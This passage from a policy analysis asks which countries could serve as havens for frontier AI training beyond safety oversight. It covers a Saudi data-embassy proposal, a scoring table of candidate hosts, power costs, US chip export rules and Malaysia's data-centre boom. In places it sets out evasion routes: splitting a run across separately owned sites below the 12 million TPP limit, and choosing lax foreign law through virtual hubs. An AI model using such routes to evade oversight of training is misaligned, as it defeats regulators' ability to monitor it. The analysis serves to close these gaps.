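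- Indonesia and Thailand had ethical guidance and were drafting binding rules in 2025. Malaysia was also preparing an AI law, though its controls on the chips themselves matter more here.
- Paraguay and Ethiopia had no general AI law at the end of 2025, though Ethiopia had adopted a national AI policy.

Norway is a useful comparison because it has cheap hydropower and a competent government but oversees its data centers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that data center operators there must register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. This requirement does not regulate training runs, but the authorities would at least know that a large cluster existed and roughly what it was for, while those in the ten candidate countries might not. Norway also applies much EU law through the European Economic Area, and in 2025 its government published a draft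 law to adopt the AI Act.

### Saudi Arabia's proposal for data embassies

Saudi Arabia has no law specific to AI. It relies on data protection law, cybersecurity controls and the licensing of cloud services and data centers, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. The government has issued several new AI policies this year. Some are non-binding, but the consultancy DGA Group expects binding rules to follow (*Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, 2026).

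A separate Saudi proposal is more unusual. In April 2025 the communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. These sites are often called data embassies. Estonia already has one in Luxembourg, where it stores backup copies of government records. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub in the draft:

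- In a private hub, a foreign government would host its own data. The staff, premises and equipment would have immunities set out in an agreement between the two countries.
- In an extended hub, a foreign company would operate under its own country's law. That country's government would have to guarantee that the company obeyed it.
- In a virtual hub, a service provider would choose a foreign law to govern its customers' software and data. It could choose only the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated.

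These arrangements would replace Saudi oversight with another country's. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* says the foreign state's authorities would handle oversight, investigation and enforcement for customers' content. If that state had strict AI rules, the hub would be no use as a haven. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the draft as a way to apply the EU's AI Act in Saudi Arabia.

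The virtual hub is the most likely of the three to create a haven. A developer could rent the cluster through a subsidiary incorporated in a country with no AI law, and the provider could then choose that country's law. As with a ship under a flag of convenience, Saudi Arabia would have given up most of its authority over the content of a cluster on its own territory to a government with no rules to enforce.

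The draft would let Saudi authorities act if they reasonably believed that a customer's processing might harm the kingdom or another state, and it would let the Council of Ministers end any hub arrangement to protect national security. But the law's provisions would continue to apply for at least 120 days after termination so that customers could move their data elsewhere. A 100-day training run could finish within that period unless the authorities used their other powers.

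Data embassies might also increase American oversight. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, cited a Bloomberg report that the United States could use them to control computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep it away from China. Saudi Arabia had still not enacted the draft law when CMS updated its guide in 2026. Interest in the idea extends beyond Saudi Arabia, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) includes a proposed framework for "digital embassies".

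### Scoring ten candidates and Norway

A simple score from 0 to 3 on each of five measures makes the comparison easier to check:

- Power: 3 for industrial electricity at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour or less and supply to spare, 2 for one of those, and 1 for neither.
- AI capacity: 3 for hundreds of megawatts in operation, 2 for tens of megawatts, 1 for a small amount or a site under construction, and 0 for nothing publicly known. The main sources are the two censuses and Epoch AI.
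- Cables: 3 for many international cables on several routes, 2 for fewer routes, and 1 for a landlocked country that depends on its neighbours.
- Chip access: 3 if suppliers have delivered large numbers of recent chips, 2 for moderate deliveries or a large order with a named supplier, 1 for small numbers, and 0 for no known order. American licensing decisions affect this measure heavily.
- Light law: 3 for no general AI law, 2 for an AI law without compute reporting or a formal draft of one, 1 for a duty to register data centers, and 0 for enforced reporting of large runs.

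The scores are judgements, and those for power and cables are the least reliable because they rest on general information about tariffs and geography. Large customers negotiate their own electricity prices, and cable owners seldom disclose their spare capacity. A local expert might change any of these scores by a point.

Each of the last two columns shows the product of the five scores, with one score counted twice. One column counts AI capacity twice, which suits a developer who wants to start training soon, and the other counts light law twice, which suits a developer who cares most about avoiding oversight and can wait.

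| Country | Power | AI capacity | Cables | Chip access | Light law | Capacity counted twice | Law counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 324 | 216 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 144 | 216 |
| India | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 72 | 108 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 54 | 162 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 48 | 24 |
| Thailand | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
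| Brazil | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Indonesia | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Paraguay | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethiopia | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores is better than adding them, because nothing can make up for a lack of chips. Paraguay has none, so multiplying gives it a zero, which is right for a developer who wants to train a model there now. Adding would give it a misleading 7 out of 15, just below Indonesia and Kazakhstan on 8, because it has cheap power and no AI law.

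Malaysia ranks first when capacity counts double. If law counts double instead, the United Arab Emirates ties with Malaysia, Saudi Arabia overtakes India, and Norway drops from fifth place to joint sixth. The top four countries are the same either way. The scores are meant only for ranking, so Malaysia's 324 does not make it more than twice as suitable as a country with 144.

Malaysia's lead also depends on its chip supply. If its chip access fell from 3 to 1, its score with capacity counted twice would drop to 108, behind the United Arab Emirates. A supplier or a foreign government could therefore change the ranking even if Malaysian law stayed the same.

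Multiplication has its own weakness because it rewards a country for having more than a developer needs. Once a country can supply the 7,200 H100s and 9 megawatts needed for a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run, another gigawatt makes little difference. By that standard, the first phase of Humain's project would be large enough to make Saudi Arabia a possible host. Landlocked countries would not be at much of a disadvantage, since low-communication training works over modest links. Splitting a run therefore helps middling candidates, though a country without chips still could not host part of it.

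The scores also leave out physical danger. Argaam's *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 'Year of AI'* (2026) reports that at the same meeting in March, the cabinet condemned Iranian attacks on Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, which it said had targeted airports, oil facilities and other civilian sites. A developer might accept that risk for a site hosting a quarter of a training run, since the other sites could continue, but the owner of a multibillion-dollar cluster has more to lose.

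### How quickly Kazakhstan's score could change

Kazakhstan is near the bottom of the table mainly because its big cluster doesn't exist yet. The government and Firebird, an American company that works closely with Nvidia, are developing a site called Data Center Valley at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city in the north. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan's Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions* reports agreements worth $10 billion for 100,000 advanced chips, with operations due to start in 2027. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

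The project would be a big change for Kazakhstan, which keeps all its government data in one 6-megawatt data center, according to Interfax (2026). In July the prime minister said partners were rolling out 250 megawatts, according to *Kazakhstan Says $10 Billion AI Data Center Project Is Moving Into Deployment* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026). In late August the site, in the steppe beside a Soviet-era power station, was still under construction.

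If the cluster opens as planned, Kazakhstan's scores for AI capacity and chip access could both rise to 3. Because capacity is counted twice, its total would rise from 8 to 108, above India's current score. A single project can change the score this much in any country with little existing capacity, so a ranking of potential havens needs updating at least once a year.

Euronews (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's government advertises low energy costs, tax incentives, international connectivity and simpler procedures for large investments. That list does not include lenient treatment of AI. Kazakhstan has little spare electricity. Its power stations generated a record 123.1 terawatt-hours in 2025, but consumption reached 124.6. A constant 250-megawatt load would use another 2.2 terawatt-hours a year, more than the existing shortfall of 1.5. The Times of Central Asia's *Can Kazakhstan Power Its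 AI Ambitions?* (2026) cites an estimate that the full 1-gigawatt campus could use up to 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, around 7% of the national total.

The site has power for now. Olzhas Bektenov, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, said that 300 megawatts was already available there. But if the government has to ration electricity in a cold winter, it may find it hard to explain why a foreign company's chips should keep running.

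The project also depends on an American company and American chips, so the US government would have a say in who uses the cluster, whatever Kazakh law allows. The project would make Kazakhstan a plausible host for part of a large run, but one that other governments could still influence.

### How much cheap electricity is worth

Countries such as Kazakhstan and Paraguay promote themselves to data center companies partly on cheap power. The savings are small compared with the cost of the chips.

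A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. That costs about $88 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and about $35 million at 4 cents, so running the site in the cheaper country saves the owner about $53 million a year. The actual saving is usually lower because AI data centers use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI's estimate. At that level of use, the saving would be between $32 million and $42 million.

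The chips cost far more. Epoch AI's data include a planned Oracle cluster with about 131,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would need 262 megawatts and $6.6 billion of hardware, or about $2.5 billion per 100 megawatts. A more recent figure, based on the Kazakh project, is about $4 billion per 100 megawatts, though the project's $10 billion may cover more than hardware. If the owner writes the equipment off over four years, the yearly cost per 100 megawatts is between $630 million and $1 billion. Even the full $53 million saving is only 5% to 8% of that.

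A quick grid connection can be worth more than cheap electricity. At those prices, each month that 100 megawatts of chips sit idle costs the owner between $52 million and $83 million, so a one-month delay costs at least as much as cheap electricity saves in a year. An owner can limit the loss by ordering the chips later, but then goes without them for longer, and they will soon lose value as newer chips come out. IFP argues that American companies look abroad mainly because they cannot get enough power at home, which suggests that available power attracts them more than cheap power does.

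Electricity prices matter even less to a developer who only rents the chips. A 10^26 FLOP run lasting 100 days uses about 89 million kilowatt-hours, so paying 10 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 4 adds about $5 million. Renting 29,000 H100s for that long at $2 an hour each costs about $139 million. A rental price about 4% lower in a country with expensive power would cancel out the difference.

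Even free electricity would save the owner of a 100-megawatt site an amount equal to at most about 14% of the yearly cost of the chips. Paraguay and Ethiopia have suited Bitcoin miners, whose machines are much cheaper relative to the power they use. To attract a large training run, either country would first have to persuade someone to send it billions of dollars' worth of chips.

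## United States chip export rules as pressure on host countries

The United States cannot order Malaysia or Saudi Arabia to inspect their data centers, but it can influence whether they get the chips for them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could receive. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 introduced a narrower one aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Both rules could make it harder to run a compute haven, although neither was designed to reveal what developers are training.

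### How American law follows a chip abroad

American export rules continue to apply to advanced chips after they leave the United States. The rules cover the first export, any later shipment to another country, and any transfer to a new user in the same country. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the "foreign direct product rule" extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods made with American technology or software. A Malaysian company that sells a server containing these chips to a Thai company may therefore need permission from the US government.

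A foreign company with no American assets has more reason to fear the Entity List than an American fine. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to the foreign parties on the list, and a data center that loses access to the next generation of chips is soon outdated. The pressure works much like port inspection, because the host has to keep coming back for new shipments.

Using chip export rules to pressure a host country doesn't require a treaty or that country's consent. The drawback is that the supplier country alone decides what the pressure is for. The United States has used it mainly to keep advanced computing away from China and other rivals.

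### Three groups of countries in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three groups of destinations:

- The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 others, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Norway and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
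- The barred group consisted of China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. Existing restrictions on them stayed in place, and the bureau would normally refuse applications.
- All other countries were in a capped group. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, India and Saudi Arabia, the four strongest candidates in the ranking above, all belonged to it.

The bureau said it chose the favoured destinations because their governments had measures against diversion and firms there were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The criteria did not include having an AI safety law.

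Each capped country could receive chips totalling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The United States could raise this cap by up to 100% if the country's government promised to protect the chips. Companies that qualified as approved data center operators could get much larger allocations. Orders needed no licence if the buyer's total stayed below 26.9 million TPP a year.

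The table shows these limits in H100s, with the limit from the November 2026 rule for comparison. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 limit on remote access | 12 million | 760 | 10.4 years |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Approved company in one capped country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 72 days |
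| Capped country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Capped country whose government gave assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Approved company in one capped country, late 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 | 11 days |
| Approved company in one capped country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

The caps would therefore not have prevented a training run of 10^26 FLOP, even in a single country. The bureau wanted to keep countries behind the frontier, and it set the company allocations about one generation, or 12 months, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

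### What approved data centers had to accept

Companies from the favoured group could apply for "universal" status, one of two kinds of approval. This status let a company build data centers almost anywhere outside the barred group, but it could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A firm with computing power equal to a million H100s could therefore have placed the equivalent of at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

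Companies based or operating in capped countries could apply for "national" status, which gave them the growing allocations in the table. These allocations didn't count towards the country's own cap, and several approved companies could operate in the same country.

The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, both needed approval. National applicants had to disclose their business with governments and armed forces in the barred group. Approved companies had to meet security requirements in areas such as cybersecurity, physical protection and staff. Those with universal status also had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. Even before the Diffusion Rule, the approval programme required companies to accept on-site reviews by American officials.

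One of the certifications for companies in the favoured group resembled a compute threshold. Buyers had to promise not to rent any company from outside the group enough computing power to train a controlled model, unless the bureau agreed. A controlled model was one with unpublished weights, trained with at least 10^26 operations. A cloud company in Norway would have had to watch for customers from outside the group approaching that amount, but a Norwegian or American customer could have trained the same model without anyone reporting it.

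### The case for the Diffusion Rule and the objections to it

The rule would have helped against compute havens mainly by showing the American government where large clusters were. A worldwide licence requirement would have given the bureau much of the information it wanted about the location, user and purpose of advanced chips. Splitting a run would not have helped a developer much, because even a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run over 100 days needs about 7,200 H100s, or 114 million TPP, more than four times the yearly limit for small orders. Even under the small-order exception, exporters had to notify the bureau of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

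The rule also gave governments a reason to cooperate, since a country could double its chip allocation by offering assurances. The tax haven campaigns took years to create a similar incentive. But the assurances were about protecting the chips, so a country could have earned the larger allocation while letting developers train whatever they liked.

The chip industry strongly opposed the rule. In comments to the bureau, the SIA (2025), the trade association for American chip companies, complained that the outgoing administration had finished a complex new system in its last days without formally consulting the industry. The association called the rule "poorly calibrated", argued that it would weaken American leadership, and rejected the bureau's claim that it would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected.

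US allies also objected to the rule. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, so companies in Warsaw faced limits that companies in Berlin did not, even though they share a single market. The European Commission said it was concerned as soon as the rule came out. Microsoft warned that countries whose chip imports were capped would turn to Chinese suppliers.

Microsoft's warning was probably premature, since Chinese companies could not make enough advanced chips for their own market, let alone replace Nvidia elsewhere. The diplomatic objection was stronger. Under the rule, the United States set quotas for well over a hundred countries, most of which had done nothing to help China get around the controls, and asked them to trust it to set their next quotas fairly.

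### From non-enforcement to the Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The formal repeal took another 18 months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) notes that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026.

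Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that the bureau told exporters they still needed a licence to supply companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The bureau had promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, but this requirement was older than the rule and remained in force. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, although the subsidiary could generally rent them from a neighbour.

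The Trump administration negotiated with the Gulf states individually. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance or build data centers in the United States at least as large as the ones it was building at home. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department said that G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not include the detailed terms.

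Even if the allowed chips were no faster than H100s, 35,000 of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in 83 days. The conditions the governments announced covered diversion, security and investment in the United States, but did not include a public duty to report large training runs. The deals therefore left the Gulf states' main attraction as compute havens in place.

Private bargaining is more flexible than a worldwide quota and can achieve a lot. G42 said in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its relationship with American partners. But other countries cannot check terms they have not seen, and a host can renegotiate when politics change. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed an announcement that the Commerce Department was easing export controls for the United Arab Emirates.

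### What the November 2026 rule controls

For years, American export controls did not cover renting computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network. BIS confirmed that position in 2014, and companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed built businesses renting chips to Chinese developers.

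The new rule narrows this gap by controlling the supply of chips instead of their rental. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to supply chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

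The text of the restrictions applies to data centers "wherever located", so a Chinese developer who moved from a site in Malaysia to one in Norway would face the same restrictions. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described them as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

The rule also covers changes of use. An owner who imports chips for local customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster adds that the chips remain controlled when they are built into a foreign-made server, however small the American share of the server's value.

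Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is to future deliveries because the United States cannot easily remove chips already in another country. The law firm also says some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable, so data center owners may challenge them.

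The bureau will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could therefore keep using a large foreign cluster for product recommendations, although outsiders might find it hard to confirm that it was doing nothing else there.

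The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

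The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted destinations to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Otherwise, a company that could not rent Nvidia chips might get around the controls by ordering chips of its own design.

### How much training 12 million TPP allows

The bureau calculates TPP, a measure of speed, by multiplying a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

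The limit can then be converted into training time:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 gives about 760 H100s.
- At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 760 chips perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second.
- They would take about 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 380 days, to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.
- They would take ten times as long, or 10.4 years, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Newer chips make little difference to this. An Nvidia B200 scores about 36,000 TPP, so the limit is roughly 330 of them, which together are about as fast as 760 H100s. Arithmetic precision matters more. Chips like the H100 work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, with the same TPP, so a developer who trained entirely at that precision might reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months.

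A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 38 times the permitted capacity. The limit therefore rules out renting enough capacity for frontier training without a licence, but it allows useful smaller projects. At the speed above, 760 H100s could match the compute used to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, in about 18 days. They could also fine-tune existing models.

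This is a limit on capacity, so unlike a compute threshold, it does not depend on how long the customer uses the chips. That makes it easier to check, because a data center operator knows on the first day how many chips it has reserved for a customer. The limit covers running models as well as training them.

### Whether separately owned sites count as linked

The 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data center or to the combined total of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network "as a unified whole", including through digital links. That description seems clearly to cover a cloud company that connects several of its own buildings and offers them as one service. It is less clear whether it covers a training run split across sites with different owners.

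Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s at each of four sites run by four unrelated companies. Each site is below the limit, but together they provide about 44 million TPP, nearly four times the limit, and could perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over 100 days.

There is a good argument for counting the sites in a DiLoCo run together. The description refers to what the facilities do, not to who owns them. The sites all train the same model and regularly copy its weights to one another, which looks like sharing resources and replicating data. Counting them separately would also defeat the purpose of adding up linked capacity.

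On the other hand, balancing workloads and acting as a unified whole sound like things a cloud company does with its own network. The four operators have no arrangement with each other, and their sites run independently most of the time. Only a customer's software connects the sites, and the operators may not be able to see it.

Even if the bureau decided that such sites were linked, it would have to show that suppliers or operators knew about the connection. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and companies can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. An operator who asked a customer whether it was using other sites and got a plausible denial would be in a much better position than one who never asked. Cloud providers would have the same difficulty reporting a split run.

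Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise with the bureau, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau could settle the question by counting all the capacity that a customer and its parent company rent, whoever operates it. To enforce that, it would need rental records from many operators, some with no other reason to deal with the American government.

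The uncertainty over how the rule defines linked data centers matters less for the largest runs. To train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a Chinese developer would need nearly 40 separate sites below the limit, each with an operator who might ask questions. Runs around 10^25 FLOP would need only four sites, so the definition could decide whether the rule covers those runs.

### Threats to countries that tolerate evasion

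The November rule targets governments as well as companies. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower country status under American export rules. It can also put companies and individuals on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

Import restrictions would extend the pressure beyond AI. A country that exports electronics or clothing to the United States could lose far more from them than it earns from hosting data centers. The threat of that loss may persuade a government that profits from lax oversight to tighten it, but it is poorly suited to a government that has too few inspectors. The United States will have to distinguish between the two, and it may be tempted to treat a trading rival more harshly than a friendly country.

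The rule had visible effects within a week. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro then told buyers. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

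The rule requires licences for these countries but does not forbid sales. Nvidia seems to have gone further than it had to, much as banks do with customers in grey-listed countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article in the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that the newsletter counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that banks had put related loans on hold.

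These are early figures from a single source, and some of the business may resume once companies have their licences. They still show how quickly a supplier can reduce a host's access to chips. A long halt would lower Malaysia's ranking among possible havens and also hurt data centers that have never had a Chinese customer.

### A rule about who the customer is

The November rule is poorly suited to stopping a developer from escaping safety oversight because it depends on the customer's nationality. A hypothetical data center in Malaysia has 29,000 H100s and three possible customers, each planning a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

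An American developer could have its own chips delivered without a licence, provided the supplier reported them to the Commerce Department. The developer would not have to disclose the training run or any safety tests. If a French developer rented chips from a Malaysian company, the company would need a licence to import them, but the new limit on remote access would not apply to the French run. A Chinese developer's run would put the data center far above that limit, so the supplier or operator would need a licence, even if the developer had disclosed its plans to safety regulators.

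The exemption for American companies makes sense if the aim is to keep chips from China, since the government has other ways to supervise companies at home. But it weakens the rules as a measure against compute havens, much as the American exemption weakens the global minimum tax, because it leaves out many of the developers who can afford very large runs.

The bureau's stated reasons, which include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, partly overlap with the concerns of AI safety regulators. But the bureau is worried about who might use a model for these purposes, while safety regulators also worry about what a model might do even when its developer means well.

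The rule could still help safety regulators indirectly, because data centers and chip exporters must now investigate who owns their customers, including through indirect holdings. Those records would help anyone trying to trace a split run through several subsidiaries. The United States could also make new licenses conditional on reporting every run above 10^26 FLOP, whatever the customer's nationality. The rule, which is aimed at China, would then also cover havens, but the United States would have to remove the exemption for American companies.

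### Supporters, critics and a possible shift to Chinese chips

Supporters argue that controls on physical shipments make little sense if Chinese developers can rent the same chips in a nearby country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to bypass the controls. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

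Smuggling is a separate part of that total, and the limit on remote access does not directly address it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China itself. The licences for the five countries are more relevant to smuggling because they let officials examine a buyer before the chips leave.

Many supporters also want Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau clear authority over rented computing. The November rule depends on a transfer of chips or a change in their use, so it applies less clearly to a cluster that has been in place for years. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Washington research group IAPS, supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block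 China from indirect access* that the House of Representatives has passed the bill.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving the United States such broad power over an international service. It expects the success of any controls to depend on their scope and on how well technical enforcement works. American Action Forum's *AI export controls balancing national security and AI innovation* accepts that the bill would probably restrict adversaries but warns that it would probably also slow AI development in the United States. SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions but says that badly designed ones damage American interests.

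Enforcement is the most practical concern. In 2025 the bureau had about a dozen officers abroad, and they had to check controlled goods of every kind. An officer can visit a data center and count its chips, but finding out who is using them means examining contracts, payments and network records. The rule leaves most of this work to companies, which have a commercial reason not to look closely at a big customer. But they may have a stronger incentive to avoid losing future chips, at least while they think the bureau can catch them.

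The bureau's announcement said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that they had never seen such an arrangement before. Officials issued the 132-page text without asking for comments first, which may explain why basic points such as the meaning of linked data centers still need clarifying.

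American policy is also hard to interpret because the government is willing to let companies sell China some of the chips it restricts elsewhere. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the bureau considers applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as an H100. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships for use in the United States, an outside laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access. The United States may therefore approve the sale of chips to a Chinese company in Beijing while requiring a licence for that company to rent large numbers of the same chips in Johor.

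The policy has some logic because approved sales let the government control quantities and conditions, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that it creates ambiguity and enforcement problems. Host countries may reasonably wonder whether the United States is asking them to turn away customers that American suppliers will soon serve directly. The November rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi during a fragile trade truce. A future trade deal could weaken the rule.

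SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and using foreign data centers mainly to run their finished models. That would reverse the current compromise of training abroad and running models at home. It would also increase demand for Chinese chips, and some host countries might buy them too if they decided American supply was unreliable.

A host that filled its data centers with Huawei chips would be much less exposed to American pressure. For now, few hosts could do this on a large scale, because Epoch AI's low projection for Huawei's output suggests that China would need nearly all of those chips itself.

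## Malaysia's data center boom and its response to chip diversion

Malaysia is the best available test of whether outside pressure can change a host country's policy. It ranked first among the possible hosts above, it depends on American chips, and the United States has pressed it to control them since at least March 2025. The Malaysian government has made several concessions, sometimes within days. But they concern where chips go and who rents them, and none so far would let the government see what a developer is training.

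### Why data centers moved to Johor

The boom began with a shortage of room for data centers in Singapore. They used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, and the government stopped approving new ones from 2019 until 2022. Since then it has allowed only limited growth. A 2024 plan offered operators at least 300 megawatts of new capacity, with preference for efficient designs.

The Malaysian state of Johor is separated from Singapore by a strait about a kilometre wide. It had cheap land, spare grid capacity, and cables that carry data to Singapore in well under a millisecond, so an operator could serve Singaporean customers almost as well from Johor as from Singapore. In 2024 the American firms Microsoft and Google and the Chinese firm ByteDance, which owns TikTok, each announced investments of around $2 billion in Malaysia. The country also appealed to Chinese firms because American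 chips could legally be exported there.

Data centers grew from 0.4% of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 (RM1.25 billion) to 43.9% in the first half of 2026 (RM95.8 billion), according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had reached RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) across 86 projects by the end of September, though this figure also includes cloud computing.

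If the two figures cover roughly the same projects, approvals slowed from about RM16 billion a month in the first half of the year to RM9 billion a month in the third quarter. That was before the events of November, so the new American rule can't be the only reason for a slowdown.

### How much of the capacity exists

Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister for investment, trade and industry, told reporters on 4 November that Malaysia's 117 approved data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. Only 55 of them were operating in November, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The rest are under construction or still planned. Teoh gives the industry's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts, about 6% of the approved maximum.

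Much of the approved capacity will probably never open. Peninsular Malaysia's electricity demand peaked at about 20 gigawatts in 2024, less than these projects alone could use. A data center typically costs around $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips, so building all of them would cost more than $200 billion. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

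Operators also have a reason to ask for more power than they need. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators reserve power early to lock in the price, because the possible profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026) reported in October that the government will make operators pay for electricity capacity they commit to but do not use.

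A developer who needs a host in the next few months can use only the 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity already running in Malaysia. But a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 4% of that, even with cooling, provided the sites had enough of the right chips.

### Why Chinese companies could rent there legally

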